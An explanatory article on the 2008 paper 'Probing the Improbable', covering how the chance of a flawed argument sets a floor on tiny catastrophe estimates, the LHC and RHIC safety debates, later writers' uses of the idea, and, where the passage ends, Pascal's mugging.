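# The influence of "Probing the Improbable" on reasoning about existential risk

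## What does "Probing the Improbable" argue?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Humanity has never gone extinct, so estimates of the probability of extinction can't come from past frequency and have to rest on other arguments, such as ones from physical theory or the ages of stars. The resulting estimates are often tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the calculation is sound. When the calculated probability is tiny, most of the real risk may lie in the chance that the argument is wrong.

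Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg were all at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The abstract for a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks lists them as Hillerbrand, Ord and Sandberg, but the October 2008 preprint and the version published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010 list Ord first.

"Probing the Improbable" grew out of a dispute over the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). In 2008 CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start the collider, and some critics feared that its collisions might produce a microscopic black hole or something equally exotic that would swallow the Earth. Physicists responded with calculations. Shortly before the launch, Ord objected in a post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, that the calculations left out the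 chance that the physics behind them was incorrect. He pointed out that a late nineteenth-century physicist would have given no chance to an experiment that curved space and time.

### The formula

Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Write X for the catastrophe occurring, A for the argument in the report being sound, and ¬A for the argument being unsound. Exactly one of A and ¬A is true, so the probability of X is the probability of X together with A, plus the probability of X together with ¬A. Each of those is the probability of the case arising, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe within it:

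P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The reader wants P(X), but the report can provide only P(X|A), because no argument can fully allow for its own failure.

The unfamiliar quantity is P(X|¬A), the probability a reader should give to the catastrophe on learning only that the argument is unsound. Readers can easily mistake it for the probability that the report's conclusion is false, but an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. For example, an error in calculating an asteroid's orbit does not put the asteroid on course for Earth.

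Ord and colleagues give an example in which a report's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks the catastrophe unlikely even if the argument is flawed, and puts that probability at one in a thousand too. The first term, which covers the case where the argument is sound, is then just under one in a billion. The second, which covers the case where it is flawed, is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, the likely explanation would be a mistake in the report rather than a one-in-a-billion event.

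Since neither term can be negative, the second one sets a lower bound:

P(X) ≥ P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

Lowering P(X|A) cannot bring the total below that floor. Even a report that concludes the catastrophe is impossible establishes only that P(X|A) is zero.

The floor matters only when the estimated probability is low and the stakes are large. If the chance of failure adds 0.001 percentage points, an estimate of 10% barely changes, to 10.001%, while an estimate of 0.001% doubles. The stakes matter because the addition is still small in absolute terms. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if a billion people could die, but not if the risk is a house fire.

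### Theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts commonly distinguish parameter uncertainty, which concerns the numbers put into a model, from model uncertainty, which concerns whether the model's structure fits the thing modelled. Ord and colleagues found this too crude for their purpose. It has no place for a slip in the arithmetic, or for a failure of the science that the model takes for granted. Their own concern is wider: argument-level uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether the whole argument behind an estimate is sound. They therefore split soundness into an adequate theory (T), an adequate model (M) and correct calculations (C):

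P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

To estimate the chance of an asteroid impact, for example, an astronomer takes Newtonian mechanics or general relativity as the theory. The model consists of the bodies involved, with their positions, velocities and masses, and the choice of whether to include the other planets. The astronomer then does the calculations. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the job, so Newtonian mechanics can be adequate although it is not strictly true. "Probing the Improbable" makes the probability that the model is adequate conditional on the theory being adequate, because a bad theory tends to produce a bad model, but it treats the arithmetic as independent of both.

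"Probing the Improbable" uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as its example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the way heat moves through rock. Radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, was unknown at the time, so he could not have corrected the estimate by applying the available physics more carefully.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is an example of a model failure. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The example is more relevant than most to an argument about colliders because it involved physicists working on an experiment whose stakes they knew to be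 high.

"Probing the Improbable" uses the Mars Climate Orbiter as an example of a calculation error. NASA lost the spacecraft in 1999 because a piece of control software used imperial units where the rest of the system expected metric ones.

"Probing the Improbable" supplements its anecdotes with error rates where data are available. Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues estimated in 2007 how often journals retract papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but their statistical model put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treat retractions as a lower bound on serious flaws, since a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. For arithmetic errors, they use hospital studies, which imply that about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Risk estimators probably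 calculate more reliably than health staff and have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that the difference is many orders of magnitude. They suggest a rate of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

It is unclear how much of this applies to physics. The retraction figures come from biomedicine, and "Probing the Improbable" acknowledges that the hard sciences may have lower error rates. By the paper's own count, about 38% of retractions follow misconduct, which it had set aside. A safety report that critics are eager to refute also differs from a randomly chosen paper, and a retraction rate does not show how many errors would overturn a finding of safety. The figures therefore cannot establish that P(¬A) for a collider is one in a thousand, but they make it very hard to believe that it is anywhere near one in a billion, which is nearly all the argument needs.

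### The colliders

The safety debate had begun with an older machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which collides gold nuclei. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain "strange" quarks alongside the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet. In the Brookhaven safety review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues (2000) called the proposed mechanisms "firmly excluded" by established physics.

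Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, wanted a limit on the risk that did not depend on the theory of heavy-ion collisions. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years, and the Moon is still there. But a strangelet made by a cosmic ray might fly off at almost the speed of light and break up on the next nucleus it hit, whereas RHIC's head-on collisions might leave one nearly at rest. So they considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would gather in the gas that forms new stars and later destroy the stars in something like a supernova. Astronomers know roughly how often supernovae occur, which limits the chance of a dangerous strangelet to about one in 10¹⁹ per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, RHIC's annual risk is below 2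 in a billion.

Ord and colleagues counted around 30 steps in this derivation. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, which they say would "easily overshadow" the estimate of 2 in a billion. But the 0.3% has to be multiplied by the risk if the argument fails before it can be compared with the estimate. Their claim therefore requires that risk to exceed roughly one in 1.5 million, which is a weak requirement. However, Dar and colleagues deliberately made worst-case choices, and many mistakes would not have invalidated their limit. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, did find several ways in which limits of this sort could fail, though none affected the theoretical arguments against dangerous strangelets.

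The best evidence in "Probing the Improbable" that experts overlook things is a flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found in arguments from survival. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has not been destroyed, however common such disasters are, so the Earth's long survival is poor evidence that the disasters are rare. RHIC had already been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. They replaced the argument with one based on the ages of other planets and stars and the Earth's rather late formation, and put the annual risk from accelerators below one in 10¹².

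Ord and colleagues describe this as a demonstrated flaw in an argument pivotal to RHIC's safety case. That description fits arguments from the Earth's own survival, but the figure of 2 in a billion is based on stars exploding elsewhere, which astronomers on Earth would survive to count. The flaw matters most for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light and leave no observers.

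"Probing the Improbable" omits what happened next, which supports its argument better. Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005) that the correction was itself wrong. He explained that if disasters strike existing planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough to produce observers is the same whenever it formed, so the Earth's formation date reveals nothing about the rate. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay, which would also prevent later planets from forming. Another of Kent's objections still applies to that version, because its figure of one in 10¹² assumes that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as accelerators do, while on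 the Brookhaven reviewers' most conservative assumptions the factor was only ten.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, criticized both groups of physicists for misdescribing their own limits. Dar and colleagues, for example, had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but their limit permits a high probability of disaster over that period. Kent's paper contained an error too. In 2015 Kent added a note that one of the figures quoted against the Brookhaven group had been wrong by a factor of two.

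For the LHC the worry had shifted to black holes, and here Ord and colleagues found an analysis they admired. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, made a series of arguments, each covering the possibility that the previous one failed. Microscopic black holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Even if they did not, most would begin with an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago, without visible harm. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge but not evaporate, which is odd, because both processes follow from similar quantum principles. If that happened anyway, the black hole's growth rate would depend on the distance at which gravity starts to behave in the familiar four-dimensional way. If that distance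 is below about 20 nanometres, the black hole could not grow to any significant size within the natural lifetime of the solar system. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarf stars that are observed to be more than a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so at least one of the two arguments applies at any distance. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without attaching a probability to it.

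Ord and colleagues then asked how low the LHC's risk would have to be to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, and multiplying that number by the probability of disaster gives the expected deaths. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, a figure used for illustration, then P(X|¬A)P(¬A), the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, must stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the argument has only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, must be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume so low a value without a substantive argument for it.

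All the inputs are open to challenge, and changing them could tighten or loosen the limit on P(X|¬A). Kent had guessed that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths for the sake of RHIC. Using ten expected deaths instead of 1,000 would make the limit a hundred times stricter. But "Probing the Improbable" does not derive its figure of one in 10,000 from the three layers it praises. If each layer had a one in 100 chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million, and P(X|¬A) could then be as high as 15%. The layers may not be independent, though. Kent had warned in the RHIC case that limits drawn from observation still depend on theory, so one mistake might undermine both.

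"Probing the Improbable" reaches a narrower conclusion about the LHC than some summaries suggest. It gives no probability of disaster and does not call the collider dangerous. It says that the safety report "should not be the final word", and that going ahead on that report alone would require further work on P(¬A), P(X|¬A), the acceptable number of expected deaths, and the value of future generations and other life. This work would need people from outside theoretical physics. Its authors expected the LHC to start without it. The Oxford Martin School's one-line summary of the published article says it concludes that the LHC's risks "are larger than the official estimates", which is closer in tone to Ord's blog post than to the preprint.

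### Three objections

Uncertainty about an argument might seem as likely to lower the probability of disaster as to raise it. Ord and colleagues agree that this is so for arbitrary examples. They deny it for the cases they care about, because when P(X|A) is extremely low practically any value of P(X|¬A) will be higher. For estimates close to certainty the effect runs the other way, and doubt pulls the figure down. Rearranging their formula shows what the reply depends on:

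P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

Allowing for the chance that an argument fails raises the risk estimate exactly when the risk if it fails is higher than the reported risk. That condition is hard to dispute when the reported risk is a best estimate of one in a billion, but less certain when it is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound. For example, on their most conservative assumptions, the Brookhaven reviewers could show only that the risk over RHIC's ten-year life was below about one in 100,000. Someone who trusted the theoretical case against strangelets could learn that this derivation was faulty and still put the risk far below that bound.

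A second worry is that the situation is hopeless, since every new argument may be flawed in its turn. The authors accept that some doubt always remains, but it can shrink. Two independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unsound, leave a one-in-a-million chance that both are. The doubt need not vanish, either. It has only to become small enough, once multiplied by the risk if the argument fails, for the stakes in question. (They also consider whether their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, and reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.)

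"Probing the Improbable" also applies its method to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the paper is mistaken and that readers should take safety reports at face value. In the earlier example, the reader then gives 90% weight to one in a billion and 10% weight to one in a million, which comes to about one in 10 million. That is still a hundred times the reported figure and only ten times below the one the paper recommends. The arithmetic is right, because a weighted average of a very small number and a much larger one stays near the larger one unless the larger one's weight is tiny. But it covers only one way the paper could be wrong. A reader who accepts the formula but thinks one in a thousand is far too high for P(X|¬A), which the paper acknowledges is very hard to estimate, will get a lower answer without rejecting the method.

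### Remedies

"Probing the Improbable" argues that cautious inputs are not enough, because worst-case values protect an estimate against bad parameters but not against a wrong theory or a misplaced decimal point. It recommends checking a model, where possible, against smaller and more common disasters that the model also predicts. It also recommends having other people repeat the calculations and using other theories and models to reach the same probability independently, so that one mistake does not invalidate the whole estimate. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, later did some work of this kind for a proposed 100 TeV collider. They used an improved method to recalculate how many black holes the Earth would capture, and added astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier analyses had not considered.

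The last proposal, which Ord and colleagues credit to Francesco Calogero, deals with bias. People who want an experiment to prove safe, or dangerous, tend to reach the conclusion they want. So one team should try to assess the risk objectively while an opposing team tries to demonstrate a danger, and the two should criticise each other's work over several rounds, revising their models and estimates. Ord and colleagues thought that methods like these could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. If P(X|¬A) stays the same, the lower bound on P(X) drops by the same factor.

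## How did later writers on existential risk use the argument?

The formula in "Probing the Improbable" needs two numbers that a safety report does not supply. Retractions and arithmetic errors give some idea of P(¬A), the chance that an argument is unsound, but nobody has comparable data on P(X|¬A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues set P(X|¬A) at one in a thousand in their example. Later writers who used the argument had to choose their own values, which range from almost zero to one.

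### The reaction in 2009

"Probing the Improbable" argued that the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider could contain a mistake and that the chance of one mattered, but it did not claim to have found one. In January 2009, KentuckyFC, a contributor to the technology site Slashdot, misreported the paper in *Miscalculation Invalidates LHC Safety Assurances*, which said that Oxford physicists had found "a massive miscalculation" in the safety case.

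Some Slashdot readers took the paper to mean that the chance of disaster equals the chance that the physicists are wrong. One gave the example of a tyre that Jimbo says has a 1% chance of going flat. Since Jimbo is wrong half the time, the reader put the real chance at about 50.5%. Another reader pointed out that this assumes the tyre always goes flat when Jimbo is wrong. If it never does, the chance is 0.5%. Both readers applied the formula correctly, but the first set P(X|¬A), the chance of a flat if Jimbo is wrong, to 1 and the second set it to 0, so their answers differ by a factor of about 100.

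The security expert Bruce Schneier posted the paper's abstract on his blog a few days later (Schneier (2009), in *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*). A commenter, Randall, made the same point more soberly, arguing that a flaw in the safety argument would show only that physicists had not proved the collider safe. If one paper in 10,000 is wrong, Randall wrote, a paper arguing that a pink unicorn will not impale Randall does not create a 0.01% chance that one will. This is a good objection to the Slashdot headline but not to the paper, which multiplies the chance of a flaw by the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed.

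Rob Adams, another commenter, did include that second number. As a parody, he proposed the "pencilet", a theory on which dropping a pencil fast enough turns all the matter in the universe into pencil. He gave physicists' arguments against pencilets a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, and gave pencilets a 10% chance of being real in that case. With 6 billion lives at stake, he concluded that the expected deaths run into the millions, though his figures actually give 60,000. The 10% is hard to justify, because finding a flaw in a physicist's rebuttal would leave pencilets about as implausible as before. But if 10% is arbitrary for pencilets, one in a thousand may be just as arbitrary for colliders. A commenter called JP complained that both unknown probabilities were "nearly impossible to determine".

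The most useful reply came from a commenter called corvi42, who agreed that a failed theory need not make disaster more likely, provided that all the reasonable alternative theories also predict a tiny risk. Knowing whether they do requires examining them. This suggests estimating P(X|¬A), at least when the theory is what fails, by listing the alternatives, working out the risk under each, and averaging the results, weighted by plausibility. One alternative with 1% of the weight that made disaster likely would be enough to bring P(X|¬A) close to 1%. Giddings and Mangano had done part of this work for the LHC when they asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. The method helps less with an arithmetic error, where the theory may be fine and the right answer is unknown.

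### Back to the prior

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave a more general answer in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), a post on LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning. His example is an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If he knew nothing else about the race, Alexander would put the chance much lower, because programmers write bugs and website staff mix up candidates' names more often than one time in a billion.

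But a bug could just as easily have made the figure too low. Alexander replies by using the prior, the probability given to a claim before considering a particular argument or piece of evidence. The incumbent's chance is 50% before anyone runs the model. Only the model moves it from there, so if the model is broken, the figure should go back towards 50%. For someone who is 99% confident in the model, the incumbent's chance of losing is therefore about 1% of 50%, or 0.5%, which is five million times the model's figure.

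The same reasoning gives no cause to doubt the tiny probability of winning a lottery. Suppose Bob holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. Someone may have rigged the draw, but there is no more reason to think it was rigged for Bob than for anyone else. His prior chance of winning was one in a billion, and it stays the same if the model of the lottery is wrong. A tiny probability needs scrutiny when a single argument has lowered it far below the prior, but not when the prior was already tiny.

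Alexander then turned to the LHC. People on the forum had used cosmic rays to argue for risks as low as one in 10²⁰ or less. Alexander answered that an argument trusted at 99% can cut a probability by a factor of about a hundred at most. The limit follows from the lower bound in "Probing the Improbable". Write p for the prior probability of X, and suppose that a failed argument returns the reader to it, so that P(X|¬A) = p. Then:

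P(X) ≥ p × P(¬A)

With P(¬A) at 1%, P(X) cannot fall below a hundredth of p.

This limit assumes that a failed argument provides no evidence about the danger, but often it provides some. If a hundred physicists have looked for a danger and found none, that is reassuring even when the published derivation contains a mistake. P(X|¬A) is then below the prior, and the argument can cut the probability by more than a factor of a hundred. P(X|¬A) can also be above the prior, if the mistake hid a real danger. The limit also applies only to a single argument, and a second, independent one can lower the probability further.

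The larger difficulty is choosing a prior, since a new kind of collider has no obvious one, unlike a two-candidate election. Someone who begins by giving the collider a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the Earth ends up at one in 100 million after hearing one argument for its safety that they trust at 99%. Someone who begins at 1% ends up at one in 10,000. Alexander's rule explains why doubt about an argument usually pushes tiny estimates up, but how far depends on the prior.

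The connection to Ord and colleagues came from the comments. A reader half remembered a paper from 2008 or 2009 about how errors of analysis set a lower limit on the LHC's risk, but could not find it. Someone replied with "Probing the Improbable".

Alexander was partly arguing against an earlier LessWrong post, *Advancing Certainty* (2010), in which komponisto defended very high confidence. One of komponisto's examples was Amanda Knox, an American student whom an Italian court convicted of murder in 2009 and Italy's highest court later cleared. Komponisto had put the probability of Knox's guilt at 0.001 and regretted backing away from that figure under social pressure. Others on the forum seemed to think 0.001 was too confident whatever the evidence. Komponisto thought that detailed knowledge of a case can justify a level of confidence that a few minutes' reading cannot.

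Alexander doubted that anyone could judge a thousand such trials and be wrong only once. He mentioned a quiz he had taken the day before, in which he missed two out of ten questions that he had answered with 96% confidence. But another reader observed that a person with a calculator could probably classify the first thousand odd numbers as prime or not prime with at most one mistake. A careful judge might manage something similar by claiming high confidence only about obvious trials, not contested ones. Alexander conceded that the disagreement might be entirely about which cases to count.

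In a safety report, the estimate of P(¬A), the probability that the report's argument is unsound, depends on which other arguments it is compared with. The error rate is much lower among short arguments from well-tested physics than among all published papers. But someone has to judge which arguments are obvious enough to belong in the first group, and people sometimes get that wrong too.

### Flawed proofs of true theorems

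In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern starts from "Probing the Improbable" and asks how often published proofs are wrong in mathematics, where one might hope arguments never fail. Gwern gives many examples but acknowledges that the evidence is anecdotal. The German editors of David Hilbert's collected papers found so many errors that they hired a young mathematician, Olga Taussky-Todd, who spent three years correcting them. All the theorems survived without major changes, except in one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis. The mathematician Ralph Boas, who edited a reviewing journal, reportedly said that most of the new results he saw were true but perhaps half the proofs were wrong.

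Gwern writes that in mathematics, "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". P(¬A) is alarmingly high, but the chance that the conclusion is false given a bad proof is fairly low. Mathematicians seem to have other reasons for believing a theorem before they write the proof down. Gwern contrasts this with psychology, where better methods have often shrunk or reversed the published effects. Whether a flawed safety assessment is still likely to reach the right conclusion therefore depends largely on whether it is more like a theorem or a psychology experiment. The conclusion will probably stand if the assessors have several informal reasons for thinking a machine safe and have written out one of them badly, but it may not if the whole case depends on one model.

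Gwern also notes that allowing for mistakes about how severe a catastrophe would be tends to lower the estimated existential risk, the reverse of the usual effect. An asteroid expected to kill everyone is no longer an extinction risk if it would kill only half of humanity. If it is even more powerful than expected, the extinction risk is no greater, because everyone was already expected to die. Ord and colleagues had noted the same effect for probabilities close to certainty.

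### Bostrom's restatement

Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which made the case for treating existential risk as a moral priority. Bostrom directed the institute where Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg had written "Probing the Improbable". He cites their paper and redraws its diagram under the label "meta-level uncertainty", with a thin black stripe for the calculated risk next to a grey area for the chance that the calculation is wrong. He says that this uncertainty often dominates for risks that involve poorly understood natural phenomena, complex social dynamics or new technology.

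Bostrom also writes that the probability of catastrophe given a crucial flaw in the argument "may be fairly high", whereas Ord and colleagues had tried one in a thousand. If P(¬A), the probability of such a flaw, is one in a thousand and "fairly high" means 10%, the total probability is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the figure in the original example.

He gives little support for this. He notes that apparently sound analyses have sometimes turned out to be crucially flawed, but that is evidence about P(¬A), not about how likely a catastrophe is if the analysis is flawed. He comes closest to an argument with the example of an empty cave, which is unsafe for you if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it. That is a sensible way to think about risk, but how unsafe the cave is still depends on how common lions are in caves.

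The argument is also hard to apply to new technology. "Probing the Improbable" corrects calculations that give an extremely low probability. Bostrom says that the largest risks this century may lie in speculative scenarios for which no rigorous method yields a precise probability, so there is often no such calculation to correct. The argument can stop someone from declaring a technology safe because of one calculation, but it gives no reason to think the technology is dangerous.

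### In court

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), law professor Eric Johnson asks how a judge should handle a request to halt an experiment that might destroy the planet. He borrows two error rates from Ord and colleagues: as many as one in 100 life-science articles may deserve retraction, and about one in 10 articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* has flawed statistics. Johnson calculates a "total ceiling on risk" at the LHC by assuming that disaster is certain if the safety assessment is flawed. He argues that this ceiling must then be mostly the chance of such a flaw.

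That is valid as a ceiling, because P(X) cannot exceed P(X|A) + P(¬A). But it sets P(X|¬A) at 1, and a ceiling of 1% or 10% would apply to any experiment, including ones that nobody fears. The 10% figure is particularly weak, because Ord and colleagues had reported it as the share of statistical results, not articles, with errors, and said that most were rounding and transcription slips. Johnson does add that a wrong assessment would not make the collider dangerous, and calls the remaining risk only "plausibly significant".

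His practical proposal does not need the number. Because judges cannot check the physics, he wants them to examine the physicists' organisation, their community's norms, and their career stakes in the outcome. All five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety came from CERN's own theory division. He also wants judges to be warier of long, complicated safety arguments than of simple ones, because each judgement call is another chance for bias to affect the result. These considerations are all relevant to P(¬A), the probability that the safety argument is unsound.

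Johnson traces how the case that colliders posed no danger from black holes changed over time. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC could. CERN reported in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate, but in 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation cast doubt on it. CERN then commissioned the astrophysical case of 2008. Johnson suspects that the physicists were defending a conclusion they had already reached. The history is also consistent with a kinder reading, suggested by Gwern's examples from mathematics, in which the conclusion was right all along but the early arguments for it were poor.

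### The survival record

For natural hazards there is better evidence about the risk if an argument fails. Humanity has lived with asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars for its whole history. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall turned this into numbers in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019). Suppose that natural causes have the same probability μ of ending humanity every year. The chance of surviving n years is then:

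(1 − μ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−μn)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual extinction rate, μ, were one in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be less than one in a million. If μ were one in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%. They concluded that the true rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The genus *Homo* has lasted about ten times as long, which tightens the second bound to one in 870,000.

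The calculation needs no model of asteroids or volcanoes, and it covers even natural hazards that nobody has thought of. If an astronomer's estimate of the asteroid risk turns out to rest on a mistake, the survival record is unaffected. The longer record suggests that the total natural extinction risk is probably below about one in 8,700 per century, which gives an evidence-based upper limit for P(X|¬A).

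The bound also rests on an argument that could be wrong. It assumes a steady rate, and it faces the problem Tegmark and Bostrom had raised about colliders, that observers always find that their own species has survived. Bostrom, who makes the survival argument in words, grants that this weakens it somewhat, while Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors argued that it was unlikely to change their bounds. The record also covers only hazards that humanity has already survived, so it does not help estimate the risk from new technology, where Bostrom expects most of the risk to be.

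Ord used the survival record again in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He notes that it works best for outright extinction and less well for a permanent collapse of civilisation. It also doesn't apply neatly to natural pandemics, because air travel and modern medicine have changed how diseases spread. Ord also returns to failed calculations in the book. He writes that of the two major thermonuclear calculations physicists made one summer at Berkeley, "they got one right and one wrong".

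*The Precipice* also contains a table of Ord's own estimates for the next hundred years, from about one in 10 for artificial intelligence not aligned with human values down to one in a billion for stellar explosions. According to the caption, each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Michael Aird was surprised that the range was so narrow ("Only a factor of 3?!") and thought that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain reasonable even after years of research. In the comments, Aird added that Ord was among the main people arguing that estimates should allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind them, which made the narrow range odder.

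One commenter replied that the range might mostly reflect rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can introduce an error of at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3. This could explain the range for one in 1,000, but not for one in 30 or one in 50, which are also in the table. The same commenter made a better point, that the figures are Ord's degrees of belief. A degree of belief should already include the chance that the argument is wrong, so the factor of 3 describes how much new information might change Ord's estimates. Aird accepted that the figures were degrees of belief but was still surprised that Ord expected them to change so little. He also allowed that Ord may have meant that an error of a factor of 3 would be unsurprising and a larger one was possible.

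The criticism is strongest for the lowest estimate in the table, the one-in-a-billion risk from exploding stars. If that figure already allows for error, then P(X|¬A) × P(¬A) must be below one in a billion. With the one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw that Ord and his co-authors used in 2008, P(X|¬A) must be below one in a million. The survival record alone is not enough to establish this, because its upper limit for all natural hazards combined is more than a hundred times higher. Ord would need either further evidence that exploding stars make up a very small part of natural risk or unusually high confidence in the astronomy.

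### Reviews of method

The argument has had less influence on academic work about how to estimate existential risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims and rated ten kinds of method, from expert surveys to large scientific models. They do not mention "Probing the Improbable" in their text or notes, though they raise similar concerns. One of their four criteria is how well a method handles uncertainty, including whether it tends to ignore or compound sources of error. On this criterion, they rate extrapolation from past data, the group that includes the collider studies, low and individual opinion very low.

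Their most striking example concerns the risk that a laboratory-made flu virus escapes and starts a pandemic. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model, but their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million. This gap came from parameter uncertainty, the most ordinary kind, and doesn't include any uncertainty about whether the model itself was right.

Beard and colleagues recommend following the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which states how likely a finding is and, separately, how confident its authors are in it. "Probing the Improbable" would combine both into one probability. Reporting them separately means the authors don't have to invent a value for P(X|¬A), but whoever acts on the report then has to.

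## Does the argument oblige us to act on tiny probabilities?

Someone can accept that a catastrophe is more likely than a safety report says and still deny that small probabilities of vast harm should decide what people do. "Probing the Improbable" supports the first claim with ordinary probability theory, but deciding what to do also requires a rule for making choices. The usual rule is to maximise expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Ord and colleagues tried to rely on a weaker assumption, only that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, which also holds for people who are especially averse to large losses. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 6.5 billion people is then at least as bad as 6,500 certain deaths. They wrote that their method could go wrong only if decision theory itself had a flaw,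 "which would be very big news".

But the assumption excludes anyone who ignores probabilities below some cutoff, as some respectable people have done. The philosopher David Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, mentions that Condorcet put the cutoff at around one in 100,000 and Borel at one in a million. The limit that Ord and colleagues derived for the LHC, about 1.5 in 10 million, is below both, so Condorcet or Borel could have accepted every probability in the paper and still started the collider.

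### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in which a tiny probability of an enormous payoff appears to oblige a person to give in to an absurd demand. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) introduced it in the blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our simulated world to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is an exponent tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

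Yudkowsky worried that the threat, though absurdly improbable, might not be improbable enough to ignore. In formal versions of Occam's razor, a hypothesis gets less probable as its shortest description gets longer. A few symbols can describe a gigantic number, so the stranger can make the threat bigger much faster than its probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was sure that nobody should pay but could not satisfactorily explain why.

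Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a magical reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet now. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected return is 100 happy days, more than the one he would give up, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

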